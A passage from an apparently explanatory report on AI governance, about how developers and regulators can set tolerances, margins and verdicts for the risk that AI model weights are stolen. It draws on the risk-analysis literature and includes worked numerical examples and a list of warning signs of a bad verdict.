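Nichols and Zeckhauser note that misranking does more harm when two chemicals are substitutes, because banning one increases the use of the other. An attacker's routes to the weights are substitutes too. Suppose software flaws contribute 0.8 percentage points to the example developer's mean theft probability and stolen credentials contribute 0.4. If analysts overstate the first figure by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 10, they report 1.6 and 4 points, and the developer works on credentials first. This removes at most 0.4 points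 of risk, when fixing the software flaws could have removed 0.8, and some of the attackers it stops will exploit the software flaws instead.

Finkel's point about omissions is also stronger for theft than for chemical risks, because attackers look for gaps. An overlooked route to the weights can only add to the theft probability, whereas an unexpected finding in toxicology can show that people are less vulnerable than scientists thought.

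A developer should use realistic figures for the theft routes it has listed, to get its priorities right, and make a separate allowance for routes it hasn't listed.

### The case for stricter margins in AI

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue for much more caution. It is part of a series for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They reviewed five companies' safety frameworks, in versions dated no later than March 2025, and found that none stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating it.

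They mainly object that the frameworks address the dangers a company has identified and assume the rest are small. They write that mature industries assume they have probably missed something important and allow for it. They also think competition gives AI companies a strong incentive to avoid honest estimates. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents call for. The criticism is hard to answer, because a margin of zero is almost certainly too small for a new kind of system.

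Collman and colleagues also argue that a bridge failure can kill a limited number of people, while an AI failure has no such limit. For theft, this is a reason to lower the tolerance rather than raise the safety factor, because the harm that follows a theft doesn't make the theft more likely. The example developer's median estimate exceeds the 0.2% tolerance calculated earlier for a more dangerous model, even without a safety factor.

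They remark that a defense covering 99% of the possible attacks may succeed only 1% of the time against an opponent that is good at finding gaps, and this applies directly to attackers trying to steal a model. Such a defense is a more extreme version of the earlier example in which one of ten routes was unguarded. If the example developer had 100 routes to its weights, 99 with a 1% chance of success and one wide open, its theft probability would be 1% if attackers chose at random and 39% if they always found the open route.

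The modeled 0.5% would need a safety factor of 2 to almost 80, depending on the attackers. The remark therefore supports searching for open routes, and using defenses that work on every route, more than it supports any particular margin.

Raman and colleagues add that the fewer scenarios an analyst has considered, the stricter the threshold should be. This rule of thumb suits theft well, where a developer that has modeled two or three routes should allow for more missed risk than one that has worked through all 38 of RAND's. A safety factor already covers missed risk, so a developer that has modeled few routes should use a larger factor rather than add a second one.

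### When caution defeats its purpose

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong demand for precaution gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. A theft test can similarly fail to give guidance if it is too strict. At a 2% tolerance, no developer can pass on the worst-case mean at 95% confidence. Under the stacked rule, if the example developer halved its risk, its figure would fall from 25% to 12.5% and it would still clearly fail. A regulator can't use such a test to tell a careful developer from a careless one, and the developer gains nothing from the improvement.

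Stacked margins also discourage honesty. Raman and colleagues want conservative thresholds but warn against setting them so low that anything detectable counts as intolerable, because this would penalize good-faith measurement. A security team that looks for new theft routes will tend to raise its estimate. If the developer is barely passing under heavy margins, its managers have a reason to tell the team to stop looking. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe the reverse problem, in which policymakers who know that the estimates are inflated start to discount them, each by a different amount.

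Regulators have their own reasons to be too cautious. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2015) that the US Food and Drug Administration gives far too much weight to harm from drugs it approves relative to harm from keeping drugs off the market, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. A regulator that passed an AI developer shortly before a theft would face similar blame, but if it wrongly failed a developer, few people would notice the lost benefits.

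Developers also worry about overstating risk. Stelling and colleagues quote a framework in which a company promises to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a model merely because it has a certain capability. The worry is reasonable, but a company with no numerical tolerance and no risk estimate can't show that anyone has overstated its risk.

### Reaching a verdict

The estimate should be as realistic as the developer can make it, including the risk it expects to have missed. Any further caution belongs in the tolerance, where people can see it and argue about it. In practice, this takes six steps:

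1. Before calculating anything, write down the tolerance, the doubts it already covers, the rule, a deadline, and the default verdict if the case is still undecided by then.
2. Calculate the mean from best estimates. Remove deliberate pessimism, and correct for any known bias.
3. Add one explicit allowance for omitted risk, either a safety factor or model doubt.
4. Use a percentile only for a stated reason, such as a legal penalty for any overshoot, however small.
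5. Find the break-even points, and ask informed people whether the values beyond them are plausible.
6. Record the verdict and what would reopen it.

For the second step, the analyst should note whether each input is likely to make the estimate too high or too low. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) do this for a model of AI-assisted cybercrime in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They describe the model as cautious about the number of attacks but "not conservative across the board", because it already assumes that AI makes some attacks more likely to succeed. A reader who knew only about the caution might mistake the result for an upper bound.

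In the third step, a safety factor suits a model that is broadly sound, while model doubt is better for one whose figure may be meaningless. A developer that uses model doubt should report the parts (1.33%, 20% and 10%) as well as the 3.2% total.

The developer passes if its corrected mean is within the tolerance and no plausible change to an input would push it over. It fails if the corrected mean is over the tolerance and nobody can defend the values that would bring it back. Anything else is undecided. The example developer reaches each of these verdicts in turn as it improves:

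| Situation (invented) | Corrected mean | Break-even point | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present defenses, 10% model doubt | 3.2% | Passes only with model doubt below 3.6% | Fail |
| Strict limit on outgoing data, 10% doubt | 1.4% | Fails above about 0.8 campaigns a year | Undecided |
| The same limit, 5% doubt | 0.95% | Fails above about 1.8 campaigns a year | Pass |

In the first row, the developer has no evidence for a model doubt below 3.6%. Using a safety factor instead gives the same verdict, even at the lowest value in NASA's guidelines for a new system.

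In the second row, the developer has limited the chance of copying the weights out to 5%, which lowers the modeled mean to about 0.5%. Suppose the limit also stops four out of five attackers on routes that nobody listed. With one campaign every two years, the chance of theft if the model is wrong is then 9.5% instead of 20%, and the total is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 9.5% = 1.4%. But if the model is wrong, it may also be wrong about the number of campaigns. One campaign a year, which the developer can't rule out, would raise the total to 2.3%.

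In the third row, an independent review has halved the model doubt. Even at one campaign a year, the total is now 1.4%, which is within the tolerance. The developer would still have to test other break-even points, such as one for attackers who learn from failed campaigns, before recording a pass.

Different decisions about the same AI model can lead to different verdicts. Anterola and colleagues estimated whether a model with strong hacking skills would add more than $1 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. They found that it would if the public had unrestricted access, across their whole range of estimates for existing cybercrime. If access were limited to trusted customers, the result depended on assumptions they could not verify. A regulator could act on the public-access result at once and treat the other as undecided.

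It also helps to test a rule on a borderline case before adopting it. Anterola and colleagues propose that stricter safeguards should apply once the lower confidence bound on a model's success rate in a simulated network attack is above zero. They chose a bound so that a single lucky run would not trigger the safeguards. Under their statistical method, however, one success in any number of trials puts the lower bound above zero, so a single run can still trigger them.

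A pass needs an expiry date and a list of events that would reopen it sooner. For the example developer, the list might include a second serious campaign within twelve months, a copy of the weights found outside the data limit, a new theft route that its risk model can't represent, and a more capable AI model, which would attract more attackers and call for a lower tolerance. A company that follows the EU's code already has to describe such conditions to the AI Office. A fail should come with a list of what would turn it into a pass.

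Cheap improvements can still be worthwhile after the theft probability meets the tolerance. Ziosi and colleagues describe how older industries separate unacceptable risk from risk low enough to leave alone, and require companies to reduce anything in between as far as is reasonably practicable. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A theft tolerance could also have a second, lower figure, below which the risk is broadly acceptable.

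### Signs of a bad verdict

A regulator or board member who reads only the final report can still look for warning signs:

- The developer chose its margin after seeing the result. A safety factor of exactly 1.5, or a model doubt of 3.5%, would let the example developer pass with almost nothing to spare.
- The range became narrower without new evidence. If the example developer simply lowered its 95th percentile from ten times the median to four times, it could pass even with a safety factor of 2.
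- The report gives an "expected" theft probability without saying whether it is the mean or the median.
- Nobody can say which doubt a margin covers, or two margins cover the same one.
- The modeled risk fell because analysts removed routes from the model, although the routes are still open.
- The developer did not fix the number of test attacks in advance. If one attack in 100 would succeed, ten tests have a 90% chance of finding nothing and 100 tests only a 37% chance, so a developer that stops early will usually look safe.
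- No finding that anyone can name would change the verdict.
- An undecided case has no deadline, and the developer keeps running the model in the meantime as if it had passed.
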